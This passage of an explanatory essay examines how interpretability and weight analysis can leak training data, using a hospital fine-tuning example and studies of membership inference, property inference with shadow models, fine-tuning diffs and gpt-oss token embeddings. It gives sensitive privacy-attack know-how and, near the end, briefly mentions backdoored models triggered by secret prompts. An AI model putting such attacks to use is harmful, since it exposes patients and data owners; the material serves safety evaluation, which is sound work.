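# Whether interpreting a model's internals leaks information about its training data, and how safety evaluation can guard against it

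## What a trained model keeps of its data, and what it means to leak it

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The examples leave traces in the trained model, and someone who never saw them can sometimes recover part of them from the model alone. Interpretability research explains what a model does by examining its inner workings. Safety researchers want these explanations because a model that does well in a test may still behave badly elsewhere. But tools that reveal a model's inner workings may also reveal the traces of its training data. This matters to companies that publish models, outsiders who inspect them, and people whose records were used in training.

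### Training, weights and activations

A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A mid-sized model has several billion of them. During training, a program feeds the model a passage and scores each prediction by its loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

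θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Here θ stands for the weights, gₜ for the gradient at step t, and η for the step size. Practical training programs refine this rule, but the final weights still equal the starting weights plus a long sum of small shifts, and every passage in the training set contributed to that sum. The shifts are all added to the same numbers, and each depends on the weights the earlier ones produced, so nobody can simply remove individual shifts afterwards.

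Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes an input. They change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed. A transformer, the standard design for language models, represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list by adding to its numbers. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms the information at each token and often supplies stored facts.

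Most organisations start with a base model and train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which is called fine-tuning. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 50,000 letters that its doctors wrote about patients, so that the model can draft new letters in the same style. The hospital may change every weight in the model. Or it may use LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the base model and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which fits in a separate file.

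Interpretability starts from these numbers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the field's mechanistic branch as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can follow, and repeats the common comparison to reverse-engineering a compiled program. This is hard partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features. Each feature is a pattern across many neurons, usually a direction in the space of activations, that corresponds to one concept.

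*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers the main tools for interpreting a model's internals. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the topic of a letter, from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits activations into many features without a list of topics to look for. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to see how the output changes, and model diffing compares a model before and after fine-tuning. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations.

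Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can find information in the activations that the model never uses, and that some features from sparse autoencoders may play no causal part in the model's behaviour. This is a serious weakness for explaining behaviour, but it offers little reassurance about privacy. If a probe can read a patient's diagnosis from the activations of the hospital's model, the diagnosis has leaked, whether or not the model would ever have used it.

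### Four kinds of leak

Much of what a model learns from its data is not a leak. The hospital's model will learn how doctors greet one another and which drugs go with diabetes, which is what it was trained to do. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2026) separates generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data, from unintended memorisation, which is information about one specific dataset. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks that recover training data, gives Feldman's version of an older test that scores one record at a time. The test compares many models trained with the record to many trained without it, and the memorisation score is the difference between the two groups in the probability of predicting that record correctly. A letter about an unusual case scores high, while a routine letter scores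 near zero because the model would have predicted it just as well from the other 49,999.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates several meanings of "leak" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. Four of them matter for the hospital.

Membership inference means determining whether a given record was in the training set. The analyst already has a letter, or most of it, and wants to know whether the hospital trained on it. The answer alone can be damaging. If the hospital used only letters from a clinic for one rare disease, membership reveals the patient's diagnosis. NIST gives a similar example, a study of rare-disease patients.

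Property inference means working out a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of letters that concern patients with HIV, and does not necessarily identify any single patient. It may harm a group, or the hospital, which may not want an insurer to learn its mix of cases. Memorisation and generalisation are hard to separate here, since the share of HIV patients in the letters is a fact about the dataset and, roughly, a fact about the town.

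In extraction, an analyst gets the model to output text from its training set. For example, the analyst might type the opening of a typical letter with a real patient's name, and the model might continue with that patient's address. NIST reports that language models given such openings have output email addresses, phone numbers and locations, though they sometimes attach a detail to the wrong person. Attackers who start with more information tend to extract more.

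Reconstruction computes training examples, or close substitutes, from the weights, so the model never has to output the text in answer to a prompt. One early technique, model inversion, tends to produce a typical member of a class instead of a real record; for the hospital, that would be a plausible letter about a diabetic who does not exist. Wen and colleagues describe reconstruction as a search problem and membership inference as a decision problem. Someone with a perfect membership test could in principle reconstruct the whole dataset by testing every possible letter, but there are too many to try. When little is missing, there are far fewer candidates. If an analyst has a letter complete except for the diagnosis, and twenty diagnoses are plausible, twenty membership tests may identify the right one. NIST calls recovering a missing field in this way attribute inference.

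### Black-box and white-box access

Black-box access lets someone only send inputs and see outputs, while white-box access lets them inspect the model's weights, activations and gradients. If the hospital puts the model behind a web page, it gives users black-box access. If it publishes the weights, it gives anyone white-box access. Most interpretability tools need white-box access, which an outside safety evaluator may get under contract.

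Definitions of white-box access vary. Wen and colleagues use the term for full information about the model, and place mixed cases, such as a model with some layers open and others hidden behind a query interface, between white-box and black-box. NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data. That assumption suits worst-case tests of defences, but an attacker who already has the data can't learn it from the model. Under NIST's definitions, someone who has the hospital's weights but none of its letters is a gray-box attacker.

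What the analyst knows about the data also matters. Wen and colleagues sort attackers by whether they have no related data, data from a similar source, or data from the same source as the training set. A different hospital with its own letters would have data from a similar source. The paper compares ten reconstruction attacks on image models. The two that work with black-box access both rely on related data. Every attack that doesn't use related data needs white-box access, so in this small sample, access to the model's internals substitutes for knowledge of the data.

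One of the ten, DeepDream, began as an interpretability method. It starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts the pixels until the model assigns the image to a chosen class with high confidence, using penalties to keep the result looking like a natural picture. The resulting image helps explain the model by showing what it associates with the class. Attackers use the same procedure to approximate what the class looked like in the training set.

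### The limit on any analysis

Information theory puts a ceiling on all of this. Write D for the training data, θ for the weights and R for the result of any analysis of the weights: a probe's prediction, a list of features, a written report. The mutual information I(A;B) measures, in bits, how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A. If the analyst computes R from the weights alone, perhaps with some random choices along the way, then

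I(D;R) ≤ I(D;θ)

This is the data-processing inequality. The information θ and R together contain about D equals I(D;θ) + I(D;R|θ). The second term is zero because D affects R only through θ. The same total equals I(D;R) + I(D;θ|R), and since the last term cannot be negative, I(D;R) cannot exceed I(D;θ).

Analysis therefore cannot recover training data that left no trace in the weights, even with future tools. The same limit applies to prompting, because a model's answers also come from its weights. Differential privacy is a training guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the resulting model, so it also limits what either method can reveal about that record.

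The inequality holds only if the analyst has no other route to D, a condition that real systems easily violate. A hospital chatbot that looks up patient files while it answers can disclose a file that was never in the training set. If the hospital records the model's activations on its own letters and gives the recordings to a researcher, the activations depend directly on the letters, so the ceiling set by the weights no longer applies. The same is true of gradients. In an attack called Deep Leakage, which Wen and colleagues include among their ten, the attacker receives the gradient that a hidden training example produced, creates a dummy example, and adjusts the dummy until its gradient matches, which makes it converge on the original.

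Background knowledge needs separate treatment. Call it K. It may include the public base model, letters from another hospital, or gossip about a patient. The correct statement then conditions on K throughout:

I(D;R|K) ≤ I(D;θ|K)

The right-hand side can be much larger than I(D;θ) for the part of the data that the analyst cares about. Suppose the weights revealed only the sum of all the patients' ages. A stranger would learn almost nothing about any one patient from the sum, but someone who knew every age except one could calculate the last age exactly. Privacy researchers have built attacks on this pattern, and NIST cites one in which an attacker who has every training record but one uses a network to recover the missing record. To assess what its model could leak, a hospital therefore first has to specify who might receive the information and what they already know.

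### Why the limit does not settle the matter

Mutual information takes no account of effort. It measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out, and nobody has that. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this ideal observer with one who can use only a given set V of prediction rules. Let Y be the thing to predict and X the evidence. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any rule f in V achieves:

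Hᵥ(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(y given x)

Usable information is then the improvement that the evidence brings over predicting with no evidence at all:

Iᵥ(X→Y) = Hᵥ(Y|∅) − Hᵥ(Y|X)

When V contains every possible rule, this reduces to ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V it behaves differently, and encryption gives the clearest case. Suppose the hospital encrypts its letters with RSA, a scheme in which anyone may know the key that locks the file and only the owner holds the key that opens it. The public key determines the private one, so an observer with unlimited computing power could derive the private key and read everything. The encrypted file therefore has exactly as much mutual information with the patients' diagnoses as the plain letters have. For a reader who can only read, the file is noise. Writing t for the decryption step, Xu and colleagues put it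 as

Iᵥ(t(X)→Y) > Iᵥ(X→Y) ≈ 0

Decryption added nothing to the file, but it raised the usable information from about zero to everything in the letters. The data-processing inequality holds for mutual information but not for usable information, which computation can create.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, generalize this dependence on the observer. The output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks random to anyone with realistic computing power who lacks the seed, but is fully predictable to anyone who has it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a milder case that is closer to neural networks. If V contains only linear predictors, then activations that encode a diagnosis non-linearly hold a lot of information about it, but little of that information is usable. A tool that makes this encoding linear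 acts like decryption, because it lets a simple probe read a diagnosis that the activations already contained.

The comparison with encryption is weak in a way that hurts the hospital's case. Cryptographers design a cipher to be hard to reverse and then spend years attacking it. Nobody designed a language model's weights to hide the training letters, and no comparable body of work shows that recovering them is hard. If today's tools fail to find a letter, that doesn't show that it can't be recovered. Evaluators therefore need to measure how much easier interpretability makes the search, compared with spending the same effort on prompting.

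### How much a model can hold

The ceiling I(D;θ) would matter little if weights could hold very little information, so researchers have tried to measure their capacity. A model cannot hold more information than the file that stores it, which gives a first bound without an experiment. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, and training uses only part of that capacity.

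To measure how much a model stores, Morris and colleagues had to separate storage from generalisation, since a model may predict a sentence well because it stored the sentence or because it knows English. They trained models on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so any success at prediction must come from storage. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) uses the same method. Each sequence has 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048, so it carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that gives the sequence probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. If the trained model needs only 200 bits, it must have stored the other 504. The experimenters add sequences until the total number of stored bits stops growing, and that maximum is the capacity. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences that the models had never seen, and found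 less than a quarter of a bit stored per sequence.

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights, and estimated their capacity at about 3.6 bits per weight. Tan and colleagues got 3.95 bits when they fine-tuned all the weights of a very small model, close to the 3.83 bits of the original experiments at the same numerical precision. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, taught models synthetic facts, such as a country and its capital, and found 2 bits of knowledge per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines that figure with the 3.6 into a working range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per weight in an experiment with random labels. So 3.6 is a good estimate for one family of models on one kind of data, but it doesn't hold for every model and dataset.

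At 3.6 bits per weight, an 8-billion-weight model could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This estimate extrapolates beyond the largest model measured, but the comparisons below would hold even if it were well off. A pretraining corpus of a trillion words takes up about six terabytes as plain text, well over a thousand times the model's capacity, so the model can keep only a small fraction of it word for word. The hospital's 50,000 letters, at 3,000 characters each, come to 150 megabytes, and the model has room for more than twenty times that much.

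An adapter can store less, but still a lot. Tan and colleagues found that LoRA adapters store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight. They estimate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-weight model, with about 40 million weights in the adapter, can hold at least 10 megabytes of incompressible data. Divided among the hospital's letters, that is 200 bytes each, which is too little for a full letter in plain text but enough for a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis.

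Tan and colleagues also measured how much a model stores in ordinary fine-tuning, which can be less than it has room for. They trained one small adapter on 2,000 sums with three-digit numbers, and it kept only about 193 bits specific to those examples, roughly a tenth of a bit each. The base model could already do most of the sums, so there was little to memorise. They then planted random eight-digit identifiers, which no model could guess, among made-up personnel records. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the training set, 18.9 bits if it appeared four times, and 23.8 bits if it appeared sixteen times. The adapter stored what the base model could not predict, which in a patient's letter means the name, the hospital number and any unusual details of the case. It would store more of this information about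 a patient with many letters in the training data than about a patient with one.

These figures measure how many bits are stored, and Tan and colleagues point out that theirs do not measure how many a given attacker could extract. A small capacity also does not prevent every kind of leak. Membership in the training data is a yes-or-no question, so the answer takes at most one bit, and the exact number of HIV patients among 50,000 letters fits in sixteen. A capacity of billions of bits, or even an adapter's 80 million, is far more than either leak needs, so a capacity limit can rule out the wholesale reconstruction of a very large dataset but not these smaller leaks.

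## Inferring the make-up of a training set from the weights

Each of the hospital's letters shifted nearly all the model's weights a little during training, so no single weight stores the number of HIV patients in the letters. Nobody can work out by hand how the weights would differ if twice as many letters had been about HIV. Analysts instead train their own models on data whose make-up they control, and learn from these examples how the weights change when the make-up changes.

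### Shadow models and meta-classifiers

Let P(x) equal 1 if letter x has the property of interest and 0 if it does not. For a training set of n letters, the analyst wants to know the share

r = (1/n) Σ P(xᵢ)

or, in the easier version that most early work studied, which of two candidate values of r is right. Suppose the candidates are 5% and 20%. The attack then has four steps:

1. The analyst collects letters from a similar source, marks which ones concern HIV, and draws many training sets from them, half with a 5% share and half with a 20% share.
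2. The analyst trains one model on each set, copying the hospital's training procedure as closely as possible. These are the shadow models.
3. The analyst writes out each shadow model's weights as a list of numbers and labels the list "5%" or "20%".
4. The analyst trains a classifier on the labelled lists and applies it to the hospital's weights. Because its inputs are themselves models, researchers call it a meta-classifier.

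This procedure doesn't use any of the hospital's own letters. It works only to the extent that the shadow models resemble the hospital's model in everything except the property being inferred. If they differ in other ways, for example because the analyst's letters use different abbreviations, the meta-classifier may give a confident but meaningless answer.

Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) introduced the attack in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*. They were interested in trade secrets, such as which recordings made a rival company's speech recogniser so good. Their first target was an older type of recogniser, which describes each speech sound by the averages and variances of acoustic measurements. They tried to infer whether everyone in the training recordings spoke Indian English, though accent was neither an input to the recogniser nor something it was meant to predict.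 The meta-classifier, a decision tree, used the numbers for one speech sound at a time and got 922 of 1,016 cases right. When the team kept only the five sounds that differed most between accents, it got 306 of 314. One of the most informative numbers in the tree was a variance whose values differed visibly between the two groups, so the analyst could see where the property had affected the model.

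Their second target was a support vector machine that classified internet traffic. They trained 70 versions, half with web traffic that went only to Google and half with no Google traffic, and the meta-classifier sorted about 96% of the test cases correctly. This leak is less surprising, because a support vector machine keeps some of its training examples as part of the model. Both experiments compared extremes. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledged that nobody was likely to sell a product trained on such lopsided data, and a change from 5% to 20% would leave a much fainter trace than a change from none to all.

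### The order of the neurons

The speech recogniser had a fixed place for each sound, so the same number meant the same thing in every shadow model. Neural networks lack this convenience. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b)

where W₁ and b hold the incoming weights of the hidden neurons, W₂ holds their outgoing weights, and σ is a simple function applied to each neuron separately. Let Π be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Then

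W₂Πᵀ σ(ΠW₁x + Πb) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b)

for every input x. The reordered network has its weights in different places but computes exactly the same thing. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! orderings, about 10¹⁵⁸.

Ateniese and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook example. A network with eight inputs, three hidden neurons and eight outputs learns to copy its input, in which exactly one of the eight positions is switched on. After training, the three hidden neurons hold roughly a three-digit binary code for each input. Which neuron holds which digit depends on the random numbers training started from. *Lessons Learned* (2022) explains that shadow models trained separately will most likely have their neurons in different orders, so a meta-classifier that reads the weights as one long list has to find the same pattern in a different place each time.

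Ganju (2018), in *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs*, compared several remedies: sorting the neurons into a standard order, treating the network as a graph, and treating each layer as a set. The last of these exposed the most. In this design the meta-classifier applies one learned function φ to the weights wⱼ of each neuron and adds up the results,

L = Σⱼ φ(wⱼ)

and since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, L is the same for every ordering. A second learned function then turns the sums for all the layers into a prediction.

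Ganju, Wang and Yang used their techniques in two cases to infer properties that had little to do with the model's purpose. A classifier that recognised smiles leaked the relative attractiveness of the people in its training photos. Another, which detected Bitcoin mining from a processor's performance counters, leaked whether the machines in its training logs had been patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two serious hardware flaws. Knowing this could help someone planning to break into those machines.

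The attack takes a lot of computation. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) says it needs 800 shadow models for each candidate distribution, which is feasible for small classifiers but not for most people if each shadow model has billions of weights. It may also be the wrong way to use access to the weights. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022), an attack that compared only the models' predictions beat the best attack on the weights in nearly every setting. Someone with the weights can also run the model and collect its predictions, so the weights provide at least as much information as the predictions do. The paper attributes the weaker result to the meta-classifier, which has to learn what matters in a huge and complicated space of weights from a limited number of examples.

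### Patients in a medical chatbot

For language models, the best-developed experiments use medical text. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) introduced PropInfer, a benchmark built on ChatDoctor, a collection of dialogues between patients and doctors. The team fine-tuned three open models of about 7 to 8 billion weights on sets of 6,500 dialogues in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female, then tried to recover the percentage. The models learned to predict either the whole dialogue (chat-completion mode) or only the doctor's reply (question-answering mode).

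The simpler of their two attacks estimates the sex ratio of patients in the training set from new dialogues the model generates. The analyst gives the model three openings, such as a patient's greeting, and collects 2,000 continuations of each. Another language model labels each patient's sex, and the analyst averages the results. On Llama-3 in chat-completion mode, the estimates were off by at most 1.4 percentage points at all three ratios tested. In question-answering mode, they were off by 6 to 24 points. Clues to a patient's sex mostly appear in the patient's own message, which question-answering fine-tuning does not train the model to write, so the generated patients still reflect the base model's tendencies. Before any fine-tuning, 63% of the patients Llama-3 generated were female.

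The other attack also uses shadow models, but it examines the words they generate instead of their weights. The analyst fine-tunes 35 to 42 shadow models at seven ratios from 20% to 80%, has each generate many dialogues, and records how often certain words appear. The analyst then trains a regression model to predict the ratio from these frequencies. The informative words were "his", "her" and "female" in chat-completion mode, and included "ovaries" and "spotting" in question-answering mode. This attack did better where counting had failed, with errors of 7 to 11 points on Llama-3 in question-answering mode. But it depends on knowing the base model. When the team attacked a Llama-1 model using shadow models made from Llama-3, the error at the 30% ratio rose from 7 to 20 points in question-answering mode but hardly changed in chat-completion mode.

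Disease prevalence also leaked. In a separate set of 50,000 dialogues, 5.1% concerned mental disorders, 12.7% digestive disorders and 10.6% childbirth. Estimating these shares by counting topics in the output of a fine-tuned Llama-3 in chat-completion mode gave errors of 0.6, 1.8 and 4.6 percentage points. The base model's output gave errors of 3.5, 4.6 and 10.3 points, so most of the accuracy came from the fine-tuning data rather than general knowledge of what patients ask. Asking the model directly was mostly useless. Llama-1's answers about the share of women were off by 23, 4 and 19 points at the three ratios, about the same as always answering "half".

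Neither PropInfer attack needs the model's internals. The counting attack requires only the ability to send prompts. The shadow-model attack also uses only generated text, but it requires considerable outside knowledge (the base model, the training procedure, the size of the dataset, and similar dialogues that differ only in the share of women). These results are therefore the baseline for a weight-based attack on such a model. In chat-completion mode, a weight-based attack could improve little, because errors for the patients' sex are already near one point. Question-answering mode leaves more room for improvement and more closely matches a chatbot that only answers.

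Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, retrained models so that the models' output would suggest a ratio chosen by the owner. They designed this defence against the counting attack and report that it also resists the attack based on word frequencies. Both attacks use only the models' output, so these results don't show whether someone could still infer the true ratio from the weights.

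### Reading proportions from the direction of fine-tuning

Most public models today are fine-tuned from a public base model, which makes their weights easier to interpret than the weights were for Ganju. Two models fine-tuned from the same base start with their neurons in the same order, and modest fine-tuning largely preserves that order. The analyst can also subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, which leaves the sum of the small shifts that fine-tuning made. A kind of letter that was common in the data contributed more of these shifts.

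*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, July 2026) uses this difference to estimate how much of the fine-tuning data came from each of several domains. For the hospital, the domains might be cardiology, oncology and so on. The analyst needs the weights of both models and a small set of letters labelled by department.

First, WARP fills in the missing path between the two models by mixing their weights:

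θ̃ₜ = (1 − αₜ) θ_base + αₜ θ_ref

Here θ_ref stands for the fine-tuned weights and αₜ rises from near 0 to near 1 in 15 steps. At each step the analyst takes a labelled letter i, computes its gradient gᵢ, and measures how far training on that letter would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model:

mᵢ,ₜ = ⟨−gᵢ(θ̃ₜ), vₜ⟩ / ‖vₜ‖, where vₜ = θ_ref − θ̃ₜ

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a large value when the lists point the same way. With simple mixing, vₜ points in the same direction at every step, so only the gradient changes along the path. The analyst rescales the scores within each step, then averages them by department to get a table with one row per department and one column per step. A fixed formula can turn the table into proportions, or a small neural network can learn the conversion from shadow models fine-tuned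 on known mixtures.

To test this, the team fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two small and fairly old language models, on 5,000 examples at a time from four text collections. They treated each class in a collection as a domain and used 40 mixtures per collection. The table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the estimated and true share of a class, so 0.05 means five percentage points. For each model, it shows the version of WARP with the lowest average error. "Equal shares" means guessing that every class is equally common. "Membership" is a simpler method that counts the labelled examples in each class that the fine-tuned model predicts much better than the base model does.

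| Collection | Classes | Equal shares | BERT, membership | BERT, WARP | GPT-2, membership | GPT-2, WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 3 | 0.220 | 0.074 | 0.087 | 0.214 | 0.106 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 0.179 | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.200 | 0.115 |
| Yelp (review ratings) | 5 | 0.149 | 0.064 | 0.023 | 0.091 | 0.129 |
| Yahoo (question topics) | 10 | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
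| Average | | 0.154 | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.141 | 0.104 |

WARP's average error is about a quarter lower than that of the membership method, which needs only the models' losses on the examples. But for each model, WARP's error is lower on two collections and higher on the other two, and on Yahoo with GPT-2 it barely improves on guessing equal shares. The version of WARP without a trained network did worse than the membership method on BERT, with an average error of 0.086.

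Oddly, the method's error rose to 0.074 on BERT and 0.121 on GPT-2 when the team gave it the real intermediate checkpoints from fine-tuning instead of the mixed ones. They think the real path is noisier than the smooth artificial one because each training step depends on a few random examples. If so, a model's owner gains little by keeping the intermediate checkpoints secret.

The test conditions also favoured the method, because the labelled examples came from the same source as the training data. A rival hospital would have only its own letters. Huang, Goyal and colleagues leave large language models to future work. They note that these models usually go through several stages of training with different aims, so a straight line between the first and last weights may poorly approximate the path the weights actually took.

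### Families of public models

Subtracting a common starting point also helps with the cruder question of whether a certain kind of data was in the training set. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) study this in *The Reference Matters*, using a benchmark of public-style image models grouped into families, each made by fine-tuning one base model on different selections of image classes. The task is to tell from one layer of a model which classes it was fine-tuned on.

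Earlier methods multiplied the layer's weight matrix W by a small learned matrix U and passed the result to a classifier. Displacement probing applies the same step to the change that fine-tuning made, W − W_base, and to the change in the product WᵀW, which roughly reflects what the layer learned to pick out in its input. This raised accuracy on a family of ResNet models from 91.1% to 96.8%. Subtracting a random matrix of the same size instead gave 91.2%, so the gain came from removing the shared base, not from subtraction itself. A refined version, which learns what to subtract, reached 97.3% on ResNet and between 79.1% and 96.5% on three other families. A classifier that used only simple statistics of the weights reached between 50.5% and 65.8%.

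The refined version works about as well when it starts from the average of the family's members instead of the base model. It does require knowing which models belong together. Accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points when the team put the wrong models into 10% of each family's training examples. But family membership can also be inferred from the weights. A standard clustering method, given no labels, correctly sorted all 2,988 models from three families with the same architecture.

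The team also tested LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. An adapter already records the change from the base model, so an analyst doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights. A hospital that publishes only an adapter, expecting it to reveal less than a whole model, therefore saves the analyst that step. The refined method identified the class an adapter was trained on with at least 99% accuracy when it had examples of other adapters for that class. But all these experiments used image models, and Shin and colleagues name language models as the next step.

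In their ethics statement, Shin and colleagues accept that the method could reveal information about training data that a model's owner did not document. They see it mainly as a way to make undocumented public models more transparent, and point out that it recovers "only coarse attributes" of the data, within a known family. Their own clustering experiment weakens the known-family limit. Depending on the data, a coarse attribute can also be sensitive, such as whether the set contains letters about HIV.

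### Odd tokens in gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 but did not publish the base models, so an analyst cannot subtract the base weights from the released ones. However, a language model's weights also include an embedding for each token in its vocabulary, which is a list of numbers (2,880 in gpt-oss) that represents the token when it enters the model. The vocabulary is public and its order matches the order of the embeddings, so anyone can look up which piece of text each embedding represents.

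A model's vocabulary provides information about its training data even without the weights. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is built by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, so a long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in the text used to build the tokenizer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the vocabulary that gpt-oss shares with GPT-4o and GPT-5. They classed 46.6% of its Chinese tokens longer than two characters as pollution, mostly phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. The vocabulary of the older GPT-4 had none.

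However, the models may not have trained on such websites. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller dataset, so some tokens may rarely or never occur when the model itself is trained. The gpt-oss tokenizer also extends one that OpenAI had already used for GPT-4o, so the odd phrases may come from text that OpenAI collected for an earlier model.

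In September 2025 an independent researcher used the gpt-oss weights to narrow this gap. The first step was to compute the length, or norm, of every embedding:

‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e₂₈₈₀²)

About 936 tokens had a norm near 2, far below the rest. They were mostly reserved markers and bytes that do not occur in normal text. A likely explanation is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. If a token never appears in the data, nothing counteracts the shrinking. This explanation assumes that the model has separate embedding tables for input and output, since with a shared table even unused tokens would receive other updates. The published sizes support this assumption, because one table would hold 579 million weights (201,088 tokens times 2,880 numbers each) and OpenAI lists twice that, 1.16 billion, for the two tables together. OpenAI has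 not disclosed how it set weight decay.

At the other end, English words such as "accordingly", "code" and "settings", which are common or appear often in step-by-step reasoning, had norms above 200. Among tokens with non-English characters, the highest norms belonged to words in Abkhaz (a language of the Caucasus), Chinese lottery slogans and the names of adult websites. Nobody has a good explanation for this. If these tokens had been absent from training, weight decay should have made their norms small. But a norm depends on many things, and a high one does not prove that the token was common.

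The second step was therefore to ask GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and both gpt-oss models to translate about fifty of the highest-norm Chinese tokens and name the language of each, four times per token. GPT-5's weights are secret, but it uses the same vocabulary as gpt-oss, so the researcher could choose the tokens from the gpt-oss weights. GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 of the 49 phrases in the published results, and wrong all four times for 19. Claude 4, an Anthropic model with a different tokenizer, got all the phrases right, so the phrases themselves are not hard to translate.

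A correct answer is fairly strong evidence that a phrase was in the training data. A model receives a token as a number, without its spelling. Token 162657, for example, is a Chinese phrase that means roughly "watch explicit videos for free". GPT-5 could hardly have identified it as Chinese text about watching something if that number had never come up in training, so the phrase very probably occurred in the training data. This is membership inference for a short string, and it worked on a commercial model whose weights nobody outside the company has seen.

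A wrong answer is weaker evidence, because the phrase may have been too rare in the training data for the model to learn, or may have appeared only early in training. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained 44% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88% of ordinary Chinese tokens, and often could not repeat the polluted ones. They favour the second explanation, suggesting that the phrases were present in the first stage of training and missing from the later ones. As an illustration, they found a Chinese news page in mC4, a public training corpus, where one gambling phrase appeared 67 times at the top and bottom of otherwise normal text.

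That example also shows why it is hard to tell where a recognised phrase came from. It could have appeared on adult websites, in spam on a news site, or in a list of banned words for a content filter. The researcher noticed that GitHub, a site for sharing code, hosts both spam and such lists, and compared the number of search hits there with the number of correct answers. The rank correlation was 0.448. This is consistent with OpenAI having trained on text from GitHub, but phrases that are common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere too, which would make them easier to recognise wherever the training text came from.

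Recognition also does not show how much of such text there was. Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate quantities from a token's position in the vocabulary, since tokenizers merge frequent phrases earlier. They checked this relationship on public corpora, then estimated that pages related to one Japanese adult performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. They call this speculation because they have no ground truth to check it against. The method also measures the text used to train the tokenizer, so the figure applies to the model only if the model was trained on similar data.

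Other parts of the weights can be read in the same way. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) decomposed the matrix that gpt-oss-120b uses to choose its next token, which takes five lines of code and doesn't require running the model. This produced groups of tokens that the model tends to favour together, including software terms, the vocabulary of formal specifications, and Chinese characters. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the most tightly clustered group consisted of English spelled with the long s of old printed books, so Miyashita infers that Google trained the model on a large volume of digitised historical documents. That may be right, but the long-s tokens exist because of the tokenizer's data, and tokens that rarely appear in training can also end up close together. Without access to Google's data, there is no way to tell whether the cluster formed because the model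 saw a lot of old text or because it saw very little.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge and a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. OpenAI reports that it filtered the data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, but it names no sources and gives no proportions. The token analysis does not contradict this account, since a filter aimed at biological weapons could easily let a lottery slogan through. The analysis adds a few dozen specific phrases that were probably in the data and that OpenAI had not mentioned, but it does not provide the missing list of sources or their proportions.

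## Reading what a model was fine-tuned on

Unlike the base models of gpt-oss, the hospital's base model is public, so an analyst can use model diffing to compare it with the fine-tuned version. Safety researchers do this with models that strangers have adapted and uploaded. Such a model may contain a backdoor, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes as a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Auditors rarely have the training data, so they examine what fine-tuning changed. An outsider can also use those changes to learn what the hospital's letters were about.

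### What the base model adds

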